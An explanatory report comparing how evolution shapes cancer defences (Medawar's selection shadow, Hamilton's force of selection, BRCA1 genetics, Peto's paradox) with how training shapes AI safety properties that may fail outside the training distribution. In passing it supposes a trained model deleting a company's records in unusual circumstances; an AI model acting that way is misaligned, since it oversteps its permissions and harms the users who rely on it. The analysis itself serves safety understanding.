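# Selection Shadow, Evolutionary Mismatch and the Limits of Training: Cancer Defences Compared with AI Safety Properties

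## What are the selection shadow, evolutionary mismatch and a training distribution?

Cancer is a group of diseases in which some of the body's own cells gain mutations and multiply at the expense of the rest. Animals have evolved many defences against it, and in humans these work well enough that most people reach middle age without the disease. They work less well in old age and against some hazards that human ancestors never faced, such as tobacco smoke. Evolutionary biologists explain the weakness in old age by a "selection shadow" and the weakness against new hazards by "evolutionary mismatch". Both explanations start from the fact that natural selection could improve a defence only in conditions where it affected how many offspring an animal left.

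An AI model also gets its behaviour from a process that runs under limited conditions. Developers train it on a particular collection of texts and tasks, some of them chosen to make it refuse harmful requests or stay within its instructions. People then use the model for tasks that the collection may not contain. Whether the safe behaviour carries over to those tasks is a central question in AI safety. Cancer defences are an older and better documented case of what looks like a similar problem.

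### Cancer and the defences against it

The human body replaces some 500 billion cells a day, according to *Evolutionary foundations for cancer biology* (Aktipis and Nesse, 2013). Each new cell needs a copy of the DNA, and copying produces errors. In *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression*, Laplane, Lamoureux and colleagues (2025) attribute the mutations in body cells to these errors, faults in DNA repair and outside agents that damage DNA. Many mutations make no real difference to the cell, but a few let it survive better or divide faster than its neighbours. Its descendants inherit the change, some of them gain further mutations, and the most prolific lineages come to outnumber the others. This is natural selection among the cells of one body.

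Selection among whole animals, by contrast, works against cancer. An animal that dies of cancer before it breeds leaves no offspring, so genes that suppress cancer become more common over many generations. As Laplane and colleagues point out, cancerous cells generally pass nothing on to the next generation of animals, so only selection among animals determines how susceptible a species is. This report compares AI training with this slower process, which produced the defences against cancer, and not with the competition among cells that those defences restrain.

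A cancer defence, in the sense used here, is any evolved mechanism that prevents, repairs, contains or kills cells on the way to cancer. There are five main kinds:

- DNA repair mends damage before the cell can copy it into its descendants.
- Cell suicide, which biologists call apoptosis, destroys a cell whose DNA has suffered too much damage.
- Arrest stops a damaged cell from dividing, sometimes permanently; *Senescence in Cancer* describes how permanently arrested cells collect in moles, which can otherwise be a step towards melanoma.
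- Tissue structure keeps the long-lived dividing cells few and confined, while their short-lived descendants do the work of the tissue and then disappear, as Salzet (2026) explains in *Cancer, collapse, and the politics of somatic evolution*.
- Immune surveillance finds and removes abnormal cells that have slipped past the other defences.

These mechanisms share parts. For example, the gene *TP53* helps trigger both arrest and cell suicide. If a mutation disables *TP53*, the cell can survive with massive DNA damage, including many mutations that would otherwise have killed it.

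### The selection shadow

The classic account of why selection would leave an animal poorly protected in old age comes from the zoologist Peter Medawar's lecture *An Unsolved Problem of Biology*, published in 1952 and later reprinted in *The Uniqueness of the Individual*. Medawar began with the fact that wild animals seldom grow old, because predators, infections, hunger and accidents kill them first. Naturalists know what a senile mammal looks like mostly from pets and zoo animals, which people shelter from those dangers, so he called senility "an artifact of domestication".

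To show what follows from this, he asked his audience to imagine a laboratory with 1,000 test tubes. The glass does not weaken with age, but every month 10 per cent of the tubes break at random and the steward replaces them. After some years the age distribution becomes stable, with 100 tubes less than a month old, 90 between one and two months, 81 between two and three, and so on. Old tubes are scarce only because they have had more chances to break. If the tubes also reproduce, all at the same rate whatever their age, each has the same expected share in the next generation, but the old tubes as a group have a small share because there are so few of them.

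Medawar then gave the tubes an inherited defect that makes them fall to pieces at a set age. If that age is five years, the defect hardly matters to the population, since fewer than one tube in 500 lasts that long. At one year, which about a quarter of the tubes reach, the harm is serious but bearable, because by then a tube has produced most of the offspring it is likely to have. At one month, the defect is catastrophic. The tube is equally broken in all three cases, and only the number of offspring lost differs.

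Mutation keeps producing such defects in real animals, and natural selection removes those that act early in life much more effectively than those that act late. The selection shadow is the range of later ages at which a harmful trait reduces reproduction so little that selection hardly removes it. Medawar applied the argument to cancer. Laboratory mice develop spontaneous tumours at ages that wild mice "seldom, perhaps virtually never reach", so an inherited tendency to such tumours has almost no effect on wild populations.

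The selection shadow deepens gradually from early adult life, without a sudden change at menopause or any other age. The idea is often shortened to the claim that cancer strikes after people have had their children, when selection no longer operates. Medawar rejected arguments of this form because the loss of fertility is itself part of ageing and so cannot explain how ageing began. The test tubes in his thought experiment also never stop reproducing, yet late defects still escape selection among them.

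Flatt and Partridge (2018), in *Horizons in the evolution of aging*, credit R. A. Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane with first recognising that selection typically acts more strongly on early life than on late life. Haldane's example was Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited disorder of the nervous system that begins at about age 35 on average. Medawar developed this idea into a general mechanism called mutation accumulation, in which gene variants build up because their harm comes too late in life for selection to remove them. Williams (1957), in *Pleiotropy, Natural Selection, and the Evolution of Senescence*, emphasised antagonistic pleiotropy, in which one gene variant helps early in life and harms later. W. D. Hamilton formulated the theory mathematically in 1966.

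Under mutation accumulation, selection fails to remove a harmful variant, whereas under antagonistic pleiotropy it spreads one because of the variant's early benefit. Medawar's test tubes also illustrate antagonistic pleiotropy. If one population has a monthly birth rate of 11 per cent and its rival has 10, the first grows faster even if all its tubes burst at the age of two years, since only about 8 per cent would have lived that long anyway. Flatt and Partridge suggest that one cancer defence, the arrest of damaged cells, may be another example. Arrest protects against tumours, but arrested cells build up in ageing tissue and secrete inflammatory molecules that damage it.

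### Evolutionary mismatch

The selection shadow would exist even if the environment never changed. Evolutionary mismatch is harm that arises because the environment has changed faster than a population could adapt. A trait that was adequate or useful under the old conditions causes disease under the new ones.

Pale skin under tropical sun is the standard example of evolutionary mismatch in the study of cancer. The pigment melanin limits DNA damage by absorbing and scattering ultraviolet light. Gene variants for lighter skin spread among people at high latitudes, where the sun is weaker. When light-skinned people move to equatorial regions, their genes stay the same but the sunlight is stronger, and they get skin cancer at disproportionately high rates (Nery, Rennó and colleagues, 2022, *A phylogenetic review of cancer resistance highlights evolutionary solutions to Peto's Paradox*). However,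 Abbatangelo, Newton and colleagues (2026, *Multi-trait analysis of pigmentation traits in relation to skin and ocular cancers*) think it unlikely that dark skin evolved mainly to prevent cancer, since most skin cancers appear after the peak reproductive years and kill few of the people who get them. Dark skin may protect against cancer largely as a by-product of other benefits.

In *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*, Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023) set three tests for claiming that a disease results from evolutionary mismatch. First, the disease must be more common or more severe in the new environment than in one closer to the ancestral environment. Second, researchers must link it to a specific difference between the two environments, such as diet or sunlight. Third, they must show the bodily or molecular mechanism by which that difference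 causes the disease, ideally down to a gene variant that past selection favoured and that now does harm. The third test is the hardest to meet, and Lea and colleagues count only a handful of clear genetic cases.

*Approaches and methods to study wildlife cancer* defines a mismatch as the period of disequilibrium before a population readapts, so a mismatch is in principle temporary. But humans take many generations to readapt, and industry can change what people breathe and eat within one.

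### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and current systems have billions or more of them. Training is the procedure that sets the parameters.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next word or word fragment in passages from an enormous collection of text. A formula called the loss measures how far each prediction was from the actual text, and the training program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. After trillions of predictions, the model can continue almost any kind of writing, including kinds its developers would prefer it didn't produce.

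Later stages of training turn the model into a usable assistant. Developers train it to imitate examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers or carries out tasks, a scorer grades the results, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scorer may be a person, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether code runs. Many of these tasks are agentic, meaning the model uses tools over many steps, for instance to search files and run commands. After training, the parameters normally stay fixed, and the model's behaviour depends on them and on the text it is given.

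The training distribution is the range of situations a model met in training, together with how often it met each. The frequencies matter because training reduces an average. If p(x) is the share of training made up of situation x, and ℓ(x) is the model's loss there, the quantity that training pushes down is

average loss = Σ p(x) · ℓ(x), summed over all situations x.

A situation that makes up one part in a million of the training carries a weight of one millionth. A large error there still counts for more than a small one, but a model can do badly in it and keep an excellent average. A situation that never occurs has a weight of zero, and the average is the same whatever the model would do in it. (Reinforcement learning complicates the picture, because the model's own actions partly decide which situations come up.)

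A safety property is a behaviour that developers want a model to show in every situation, such as refusing to help someone build a weapon or staying within the permissions that a user has granted. Safety training is the part of training meant to produce such behaviour. Training works on averages, which makes it an awkward way to produce behaviour that should always hold. A model can write slightly worse poems on unusual subjects and still be good, but if it deletes a company's records, it has failed as a safe model even if it does so only in unusual circumstances.

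### Conditions met rarely and conditions never met

Old age and newly invented chemicals both lie outside the conditions that did most to shape cancer defences. Human ancestors did sometimes grow old, however. Williams insisted on this against the biologist Alex Comfort, who held that ageing was irrelevant to selection because almost no wild animal reaches senility. Williams replied that athletic records and life tables show a man already declining in his thirties, when nobody would call him senile and selection plainly still acts. Selection has therefore acted on late-life defences in every generation, but only weakly. More time does not help much, because few offspring are at stake. But selection has had no opportunity to act on defences against a new chemical. The chemical may severely harm the young, and selection could respond strongly if exposure lasted for enough generations.

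For ages that ancestors rarely reached, the theory predicts that defences weaken as the number of offspring at stake falls. But it doesn't predict how much protection there will be against a chemical that no ancestor met, because that depends on whether the chemical harms cells in a way that an existing defence happens to deal with.

In patients the two often occur together. Most of the cancer-causing chemicals known to Medawar worked by repeated exposure over long periods, so a tumour with a new cause also tends to appear later in life. Flatt and Partridge observe that most people now live well past the ages by which most would once have died, so the defences must now routinely work in old age, which used to be rare.

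The same distinction applies to a trained model. A conversation of many hundreds of exchanges may appear in the training data, but rarely, so its p(x) is tiny. A software tool written after training ended does not appear at all, so its p(x) is zero. Engineers call a situation out of distribution if training did not include its kind, or included it too rarely to matter, so the term covers both cases, which biology treats separately. Where p(x) is zero, the model's behaviour depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to extend what it learned in one way rather than another. A model that learned to refuse English requests for poisons may well refuse the same requests in a language that its safety training left out, but it may not, and its training score cannot be used to predict which.

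The question is whether safety properties fail outside the training distribution as cancer defences fail outside the conditions in which selection shaped them. Safety properties could weaken gradually as situations become rarer, as cancer defences weaken with age, or they could fail when a situation is of a new kind. Evidence of one kind of failure in a model would not show that the model also has the other.

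## How fast does selection against cancer weaken with age?

Medawar's test tubes show why selection weakens with age, but not how fast it weakens in a real animal, whose fertility and risk of death change over its life. Hamilton worked out that rate in *The moulding of senescence by natural selection* (1966). According to *Hamilton's Forces of Natural Selection After Forty Years* (Rose, Rauser and colleagues, 2007), no biologist who described the decline before Hamilton produced a useful formal analysis.

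### Hamilton's formula

Hamilton followed Fisher in measuring the fitness of a gene variant by the rate at which a population of its carriers would grow. Let l(x) be the probability that a newborn survives to age x, and m(x) the average number of offspring that an individual of age x produces in a year. The simplest version counts females only, so m(x) is a number of daughters. If birth and death rates stay the same for long enough, the population settles down to a steady growth rate r per year, which satisfies the Euler–Lotka equation:

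Σ e^(−rx) l(x) m(x) = 1, summed over all ages x.

When r is zero, the factor e^(−rx) equals 1 and the sum is the number of daughters a newborn female can expect in her lifetime. The equation then holds only if each female exactly replaces herself. In a growing population, a daughter born later in her mother's life makes up a smaller share of the population, because it is larger by then, so e^(−rx) gives her birth less weight. At 2 per cent growth a year, a birth at age 20 has a weight of 0.67 and a birth at 40 has a weight of 0.45.

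Now suppose that a mutation raises the chance of surviving the year after age a by a small proportion ε. Survival to earlier ages stays the same. But anyone who reaches a later age must first have lived through that year, so l(x) rises by the proportion ε at every age x above a. The sum in the Euler–Lotka equation therefore grows by ε · F(a), where

F(a) = Σ e^(−rx) l(x) m(x), summed only over ages x later than a.

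The sum is now greater than 1, and only faster growth can bring it back. If r rises by a small amount Δr, each e^(−rx) shrinks by a proportion of about x · Δr. The whole sum shrinks by Δr · T, where T is the sum of x · e^(−rx) l(x) m(x) over all ages. T is the average age of mothers when they give birth, which serves as the length of a generation. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives Hamilton's result:

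Δr = ε · F(a) / T.

T is the same whatever age the mutation affects, so F(a) alone determines how the force of selection changes with age. F(a) is the share of a newborn's expected reproduction that comes after age a. It is 1 until reproduction begins and 0 after it ends. In between, it never rises, because moving to a later age only removes terms from the sum. F(a) weights each age much as p(x) weights each situation in a model's training.

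The formula also gives the strength of selection against a harmful variant. If a variant kills a proportion ε of its carriers at age a, carriers on average leave fewer offspring per generation than other individuals, by a proportion of about ε · F(a). Geneticists call this reduction the selection coefficient, s.

### A worked example

Take a population that neither grows nor shrinks, in which 5 per cent of individuals die each year at every age. They reproduce at a constant rate from 20 to 45 and not at all before or after. Nothing about them deteriorates until 45, so a woman of 44 is as fertile as a woman of 20 and as likely to survive the year. Survival to age x is then e^(−0.05x), and adding up the births after age a gives

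F(a) proportional to e^(−0.05a) − e^(−0.05 × 45), for ages from 20 to 45.

The right-hand side is 0.262 at age 20, 0.118 at 30 and 0.030 at 40. Dividing each value by the value at age 20 gives the last column of the table, which is also the product of the two columns before it.

| Age | 20-year-olds still alive | Births ahead of each survivor, relative to age 20 | Force of selection, relative to age 20 |
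|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 78% | 89% | 69% |
| 30 | 61% | 74% | 45% |
| 35 | 47% | 55% | 26% |
| 40 | 37% | 31% | 11% |
| 45 | 29% | 0% | 0% |

Selection against a fatal cancer is thus about a ninth as strong at 40 as at 20, although more than a third of the 20-year-olds are still alive at 40. The force of selection would decline even without the end of fertility, which only makes the decline steeper. If these people could have children all their lives, like Medawar's test tubes, the force at 40 would be 37 per cent of its value at 20, and at 60 it would be 14 per cent.

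Population growth also makes the decline steeper. With growth of 2 per cent a year, the force of selection in the example falls to 39 per cent at age 30 and 9 per cent at 40. Hamilton compared historical life tables for the United States and Taiwan and found that the calculated force of selection fell faster in Taiwan, because women there had more of their children early and the population grew faster.

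### Selection past the menopause

The strength of selection is zero at every age after menopause if Hamilton's formula is applied to women alone. Harmful variants that act only after about 55 should therefore have spread through the whole population, and death rates should shoot up at that age. *Why Men Matter* (Tuljapurkar, Puleston and Gurven, 2007) discusses this predicted "wall of death", which does not exist. Among hunter-gatherers with a life expectancy at birth of 33.5 years, 31 per cent live past 55, and in industrial countries mortality rises gradually after menopause.

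One explanation for why selection continues after menopause is that men go on having children. A woman who dies at 60 loses no births, but a man who dies at 60 may lose children he would have had with a younger woman. In a model of a two-sex population with a rare variant that lowers survival at some age past menopause, selection against the variant is proportional to the number of children men can still expect to have at that age. Daughters also inherit their fathers' genes, so selection acting through old men helps preserve the health of old women.

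How long this lasts depends on marriage customs. In the data that Tuljapurkar and colleagues assembled, men fathered children up to about age 55 among the Dobe !Kung of Botswana, 65 among the Ache of Paraguay, 70 among the Yanomamo of the Amazon and 75 in a group of Gambian villages. The researchers combined death rates from hunter-gatherers with the age gaps in !Kung marriages and found that selection persists until between ages 65 and 70.

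Hochberg and Noble (2017), in *A framework for how environment contributes to cancer risk*, interpret these results to mean that the force of selection at age 40 is 20 per cent of its value at 20, falling to 5 per cent at 50 and 1 per cent at 60. The worked example gave only 11 per cent at 40, partly because it assumed too many deaths. Tuljapurkar and colleagues report about 32 hunter-gatherers aged 70 for every 100 aged 30, which implies that a little under 3 per cent of adults died each year. With that death rate, the example gives about 15 per cent at 40. Men have children later than women, which probably explains much of the remaining difference.

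These estimates assume that recent foragers and small farming societies marry and die roughly as human ancestors did. They apply to variants that harm both sexes. A variant whose only effect is to cause ovarian cancer at 60 does not harm men, so selection can act on it only if women of 60 contribute to later generations in some way other than giving birth.

### Costly defences and help for relatives

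Brown and Aktipis (2015) examine such a contribution in *Inclusive fitness effects can select for cancer suppression into old age*. They start from the premise that many cancer defences work throughout life, so a gene variant that strengthens one changes survival at many ages. They treat defence as a trait, u, that has the same strength at every age. The probability of surviving to age x is the probability of not dying of cancer by that age multiplied by the probability of not dying of anything else. Raising u does little for the young, who rarely get cancer, and more for the old, who have had time to accumulate the mutations that cancer requires.

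Defences also have drawbacks. Cells that divide and move less readily may heal wounds more slowly. A placenta that invades the womb less deeply may make pregnancy less likely to succeed, and the defence may use energy that the animal needs for growth. Each increase in u brings a smaller benefit than the last, because the chance of escaping cancer cannot exceed 100 per cent. Brown and Aktipis assume that the drawbacks grow at an increasing rate as u rises. The growth rate r therefore rises with u at first, reaches a maximum at an intermediate level u*, and then falls. Selection pushes the population towards u* and keeps it there, so some cancer remains even among the young.

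The level of u* is higher in species that start breeding late, keep breeding for a long time and seldom die of other causes. Meadow voles live less than two years and have very large numbers of young, so the model predicts weak defences. Naked mole rats are of similar size, but their breeding females reproduce for many years, so the model predicts strong defences. After an animal's last birth, selection on its own reproduction can no longer favour a stronger defence. But the defence doesn't switch off, because the animal still has the genes that protected it when it was young.

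Help for relatives extends selection to still later ages. An animal that has stopped breeding can still increase its inclusive fitness, which counts reproductive success through relatives as well as through its own offspring. Suppose, in the worked example, that every child dies unless its mother lives for ten years after the birth. If she dies at 50, all the children she has had since she was 40 die too. The whole schedule therefore shifts ten years later. The force of selection stays at its full value until 30, falls to 45 per cent at 40 and 11 per cent at 50, and reaches zero at 55. Some orphans survive, so the true shift is smaller, but selection still favours parents' survival for longer when their children depend on them.

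Grandparents can have a similar effect by helping their daughters to raise more children. Brown and Aktipis argue that this could matter even if few women lived long enough to help. If one woman in ten did, and each doubled the number of her daughter's surviving children, daughters would have 10 per cent more surviving children on average. But a grandchild carries a quarter of a grandmother's genes and a child carries half, so each extra grandchild counts for half as much as a child of her own.

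Brown and Aktipis also consider species such as the acorn woodpecker, in which grown offspring stay at the nest and help raise their siblings. Older parents then have more young and younger birds have fewer, which raises the value of survival at later ages.

It is harder to say how strong these effects have been. Brown and Aktipis propose testing their model on pairs of related species, such as jays with and without helpers at the nest. *Can postfertile life stages evolve as an anticancer mechanism?* (Thomas, Giraudeau and colleagues, 2019) cites models and evidence from living foragers suggesting that care by parents and grandparents is too weak, by itself, to explain why women live so long after menopause. Care could still affect cancer defences, since much weaker selection would be enough to remove some harmful variants.

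### Two routes to late cancer

Weak selection in later life can lead to cancer through mutation accumulation or antagonistic pleiotropy. Mutation accumulation here means the spread of inherited variants through a population over generations, not the build-up of mutations in a person's body cells. However, an inherited variant may cause cancer by letting mutations in body cells build up faster.

Mutation accumulation is a balance between two rates. Copying errors in sperm and eggs create new harmful versions of a gene at some rate μ per generation, and selection removes a proportion s of the existing ones. For a rare variant that harms anyone with a single copy, the frequency q settles where the two are equal:

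q = μ / s.

If selection against a harmful variant is half as strong, the variant becomes twice as common. By the human estimates above, a variant that kills at age 40 should be 5 times as common as one that kills the same proportion of carriers at 20. A variant that kills at 50 should be 20 times as common, and one that kills at 60, 100 times. Many genes affect DNA repair, cell suicide and the other defences, and if each has a few such variants, most people will inherit some weakness that appears only late in life.

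Williams expressed the trade behind antagonistic pleiotropy in a formula in which each effect of a gene has a size m and touches a share p of the carrier's expected reproduction:

W = (1 + m₁p₁)(1 + m₂p₂) …

Here W is the fitness of carriers relative to everyone else. For an effect on survival, p is Hamilton's F(a). Suppose a variant raises survival by 2 per cent in childhood, where p is 1, and lowers it by 20 per cent at age 50, where p is 0.05. Then W is 1.02 × 0.99, or about 1.01, and the variant spreads although the late harm is ten times as large as the early benefit.

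Williams's example was an imaginary gene that helps to harden a child's bones and later hardens the arteries. Once it was common, selection would favour any other gene that reduced the damage to the arteries. But as the damage shrank, so would the advantage of reducing it further, and Williams thought some damage would probably always remain. If cancers arise from genes like this, other genes may already have partly reduced the harm.

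Hochberg and Noble consider swordtail fish the best evidence for antagonistic pleiotropy in cancer. Hybrid males with the *Xmrk* gene are larger and compete better for mates, but are more prone to melanoma later in life. Even in this case, the harm is unclear outside hybrids. At one site, 8 of 52 non-hybrid males of a related species showed signs of melanoma, but closer examination found no harm to the fish.

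The evidence in humans is mostly indirect. Laplane and colleagues cite studies linking some variants of *TP53* to both higher fertility and a higher risk of cancer. The most disputed case is *BRCA1* and *BRCA2*, genes that help prevent cancer. Inherited mutations in these genes greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Some studies have found that women with these mutations have more children, which would make the mutations an example of antagonistic pleiotropy.

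The fertility benefit of *BRCA* mutations remains unproven. Hochberg and Noble point out that the mutations may be more common in families or ethnic groups that have many children for other reasons. They also describe a model by da Silva in which a large fertility benefit could explain how common the mutations are today, but only if women in the distant past had few children on average. Thomas and colleagues report that carriers' ovaries age earlier and that carriers reach menopause about three years sooner on average. Early menopause makes a simple boost to fertility less likely, though carriers might still have more children while they are young. Thomas and colleagues suggest that early menopause may itself be an adaptation to a high risk of cancer, because pregnancy and reproductive hormones can make existing tumours grow.

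### Does selection ignore late cancer?

Laplane and colleagues raise three objections to the common view that cancer comes too late in life to matter to selection. First, older people still help their children and grandchildren. Second, many cancers come early. In the United States between 2017 and 2019, 5.9 per cent of women and 3.5 per cent of men developed cancer before the age of 50. Third, cancer may be mainly a disease of old age because past selection removed people who were prone to it in youth, in which case its late onset isn't evidence that selection was absent.

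The American figures overstate how much early cancer our ancestors had. Hochberg and Noble estimate from a mathematical model that 0.4 to 1 per cent of people in pre-modern populations developed cancer between the ages of 5 and 40, compared with about 2 per cent in the United States today. The third objection is logically sound, but tumours also need time to accumulate mutations, so past selection may not be the only reason cancer is rare in the young.

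Selection can act on a few early deaths only if their effect is large enough to outweigh chance. A variant can become more or less common because its carriers happen to have more or fewer children than average. Biologists call this genetic drift, and it is stronger in smaller populations. As a rough rule, drift outweighs selection when s is below 1/(2Ne), where Ne is the effective population size, roughly the number of individuals that breed. Ne for the human species as a whole is about 10,000, so the threshold is 0.00005, or one offspring lost in 20,000.

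By that standard, even 1 per cent of the original force of selection can be enough. The next table uses the human estimates at ages 40, 50 and 60 to give the effective population size above which selection outweighs drift, both for a variant that kills one carrier in ten at that age and for one that kills one in a thousand.

| Age at death | Ne needed if 1 carrier in 10 dies | Ne needed if 1 carrier in 1,000 dies |
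|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 60 | 500 | 50,000 |

Selection can therefore act against a variant that often kills its carriers at age 60, except in small populations. If a variant rarely kills, selection may be too weak to affect it when the deaths occur at 50, and is almost certainly too weak when they occur at 60.

Real variants also do not kill everyone at the same age. Pavard and Metcalf (2007), in *Negative Selection on BRCA1 Susceptibility Alleles Sheds Light on the Population Genetics*, showed that this matters for *BRCA1* mutations, using a pooled analysis of 22 studies for the ages at which carriers develop breast or ovarian cancer. The average is about 55, after menopause, but the standard deviation is about 17 years, so some carriers fall ill while they can still have children. Geneticists had generally assumed that selection did not act against the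 mutations because the average age falls after menopause.

Pavard and Metcalf then calculated how many children carriers would lose in three populations without modern medicine: French settlers in Quebec in the 17th and 18th centuries, the Ache, and an imaginary population with very high mortality and low fertility. Between 15 and 27 per cent of the cancers occurred before age 45, which was enough to give selection coefficients of 0.054 in Quebec, 0.083 among the Ache and 0.038 in the imaginary population. Even by a standard ten times as strict as the rough rule, selection would outweigh drift in any population with an Ne above 130. Human populations rarely have an Ne below 100, and Quebec's was about 1,000.

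The calculation assumes that everyone who developed cancer died of it at the age when a doctor would now diagnose it. It also assumes that the mutations were as dangerous in the past as they are today, which may be wrong, because diet and childbearing affect the risk of breast cancer. But the result holds even if these assumptions change a lot. Selection would still outweigh drift in a population with an Ne of 1,000 if the average age of onset were 70, with the same spread of ages.

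The survival of harmful *BRCA1* mutations doesn't require the disputed fertility benefit. To offset a selection coefficient of 0.054, women with a mutation in Quebec would have needed about 6 per cent more children than other women, and among the Ache about 9 per cent more. A benefit of that size is biologically conceivable. But if one woman in 1,000 carries a harmful mutation, the formula q = μ/s gives a mutation rate of about 5 in 100,000 per generation, which is ordinary for a gene. Some mutations are much more common in particular groups, probably because those groups descend from a small number of founders. More than 1 per cent of Ashkenazi Jewish women, for example, carry one such mutation.

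*Evolutionary demographic models reveal the strength of purifying selection on susceptibility alleles* (Pavard and Coste, 2021) included the older fathers and grandmothers that Pavard and Metcalf left out, along with care by mothers and fathers, and examined a wide range of late-onset diseases. When every carrier eventually fell ill, selection outweighed drift in a population with an effective size of 1,000 for diseases with an average age of onset up to somewhere between 75 and 85. Men's late reproduction affected the results more than care by mothers and grandmothers did. Pavard and Coste concluded that for variants that do harm in old age, "neutrality is probably the exception".

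That conclusion applies best to variants that make disease likely. In Pavard and Coste's model, selection is proportional to the share of carriers who fall ill. A variant that gives 1 per cent of its carriers a disease at an average age of 40 faces about as much selection as one that gives all of them a disease at 70. A variant that adds a fraction of a per cent to the risk of cancer at 70 faces almost none. Selection can therefore keep the dangerous *BRCA1* mutations rare and still leave the population with many variants that each slightly weaken a defence in old age. Pavard and Metcalf similarly concluded that the mutation accumulation theory of ageing probably explains less of late-life mortality than biologists had thought, and that *BRCA1* is a poor example of mutation accumulation.

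At the most advanced ages, selection is so weak that drift outweighs it almost entirely. Selection is then no more effective against a variant that kills at 90 than against one that kills at 95, so it gives no reason for death rates to be higher at the later age. When Rose and colleagues simulated this, death rates levelled off late in life, as they do in large experiments with flies. A rival explanation is that frail individuals die first, leaving the more robust ones, but death rates also level off in highly inbred flies, which differ very little in their genes. Hamilton's theory therefore predicts a long decline in adult life but does not require the body's protection to keep getting worse indefinitely.

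## Do cancer defences weaken on the schedule the theory predicts?

Fewer than 1 per cent of people in Western populations develop cancer by age 20, about 2 per cent by 40 and fewer than 10 per cent by 50, according to Hochberg and Noble. The risk then climbs steeply. In *When Do Tumours Develop?* (2024), Bieuville, Dujon and colleagues put the median age at diagnosis at about 65.

The force of selection falls over the same years, to roughly 20 per cent of its youthful value at 40 and 1 per cent at 60. Hochberg and Noble observe that the curve of cancer risk looks like the force of selection turned upside down, as expected if defences weaken as selection does. But they point out that risk would rise with age in any case, because a longer life gives cells more time to collect mutations and tumours more time to grow.

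### Why risk would rise even with steady defences

In the 1950s Peter Armitage and Richard Doll proposed that a cell becomes cancerous only after several separate changes, an idea now called the multistage model. They studied the ages at which people developed various tumours and inferred that most of these tumours needed six or seven changes.

Suppose that a tissue has N cells that could start a cancer, and that a cell must go through k changes in a fixed order. Each change happens with a small probability u per year, which stays the same throughout life. By age t, any particular change has happened in a given cell with a probability of about ut. All k have happened with a probability of about (ut)^k, and they have come in the right order in one case out of k! (which is 1 × 2 × … × k). The expected number of cancers by age t is therefore

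N (ut)^k / k!

and the incidence, meaning the number of new cancers per year at age t, is the rate at which that number grows:

I(t) = N u^k t^(k−1) / (k−1)!

With six steps, incidence rises as the fifth power of age. It is therefore 32 times as high at 80 as at 40 (2^5), even though no defence weakens with age in the calculation. The formula also fits the middle of the human curve fairly well. Cumulative risk rises as the sixth power of age, so it should be 3.8 times as high at 50 as at 40. If 2 per cent of people have had cancer by 40, that gives 7.6 per cent by 50.

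A weakening defence could produce exactly the same curve. Suppose a cancer needs only five changes, so that with a steady defence its incidence would rise as the fourth power of age, t. If the share of would-be tumours that immune surveillance lets through also rises in proportion to age, doubling between 40 and 80, then incidence rises as t^4 × t, which is t^5 again. Even with a complete record of every cancer at every age, we could not distinguish this case from one with six changes and a steady defence.

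Childhood cancers fit neither explanation. Children under 5 and teenagers between 15 and 19 are at higher risk than those between 5 and 14, and one form of leukaemia peaks around age 4. The multistage model predicts a steady rise over these years. The explanation based on selection predicts no change, because the force of selection stays at its maximum until reproduction begins. Bieuville and colleagues argue that these cancers differ in kind from those of adults. Some begin with a catastrophic chromosome rearrangement, and many of the mutations involved probably arise in the embryo. Childhood cancers are rare enough to make little difference to the overall curve.

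### Animals kept past their natural lifespan

Most wild house mice die before they are a year old, but captive ones can live for two or three years. *The three dimensions of somatic evolution* (Rozhok and DeGregori, 2020) cites studies in which 50 to 90 per cent of old captive mice died of cancer. Hochberg and Noble report that field mice have high rates of cancer only when people keep them beyond their natural lifespan. Medawar described the same pattern in laboratory mice.

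Rozhok and DeGregori warn that laboratory mice are highly inbred, which may make them unusually prone to cancer. But inbreeding cannot be the whole explanation. *From humans to hydra*, a survey of cancer across the animal kingdom, reports that even long-lived mice descended from recently wild stock die mainly of cancer.

The African rodent *Mastomys natalensis* is a similar case. It often develops stomach cancer in captivity, although nobody had bred it for susceptibility. *Spontaneous Carcinoma of the Glandular Stomach in Rattus (Mastomys) Natalensis* gives reasons, including the skulls found in owl pellets, to think that few of these animals survive a year in the field. A tumour that appears after a year would have almost no effect on survival in the wild. But the stomachs of captive *Mastomys* also differed in structure from those of wild ones, so something about life in the laboratory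 other than a longer lifespan may have contributed to the cancers.

The shortage of reported tumours in wild animals does not prove that they are free of cancer. Researchers seldom recover the carcasses, and *Approaches and methods to study wildlife cancer* raises the possibility that predators or parasites kill animals with early tumours before the disease becomes obvious. Captive animals are more informative because people can follow them for their whole lives.

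A high rate of cancer in old captive mice still does not show that their defences have weakened. The selection shadow can leave an old animal badly protected either because its defences decay or because they stay the same but were never strong enough to hold back the damage of a long life. In Brown and Aktipis's model, old animals get cancer even though their defences are equally strong at every age. Selection acts only weakly on a mouse's survival in its third year, so a mouse could develop tumours then even if its defences were as effective as in its first.

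### Defences matched to lifespan

Comparisons between species give better evidence that evolution adjusts defences to the length of life. A mouse has about a thousandth as many cells as a human and lives less than a thirtieth as long, yet its risk of cancer is similar. Biologists call this puzzle Peto's paradox, after the epidemiologist Richard Peto, who drew attention to it in the 1970s. If mouse and human cells went through the same six changes at the same rate, the formula above would make a human's lifetime risk about 700 billion times a mouse's (1,000 × 30^6). Human defences must therefore be far more effective per cell and per year.

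Cagan, Baez-Ortega and colleagues (2022), in *Somatic mutation rates scale with lifespan across mammals*, measured one part of the difference by sequencing the DNA of 208 intestinal crypts from 56 animals of 16 species. A crypt is a small pit in the lining of the gut whose cells all descend from one recent stem cell, so the mutations they share are those the stem cell had collected. Dividing the number of mutations by the animal's age gives a yearly rate. Humans had the lowest rate, at 47 single-letter changes a year, and mice the highest, at 796.

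The yearly mutation rate was close to inversely proportional to lifespan, which Cagan and colleagues defined as the age by which 80 per cent of the animals that reach adulthood have died. Lifespan accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in the rate between species. Giraffes and naked mole rats both live for about 25 years and gain 99 and 93 mutations a year respectively, although a giraffe weighs some 23,000 times as much. At the end of an animal's lifespan, a gut stem cell has about 3,200 mutations on average. Because longer-lived species gain mutations more slowly, this total varies only threefold between species whose lifespans vary 30-fold.

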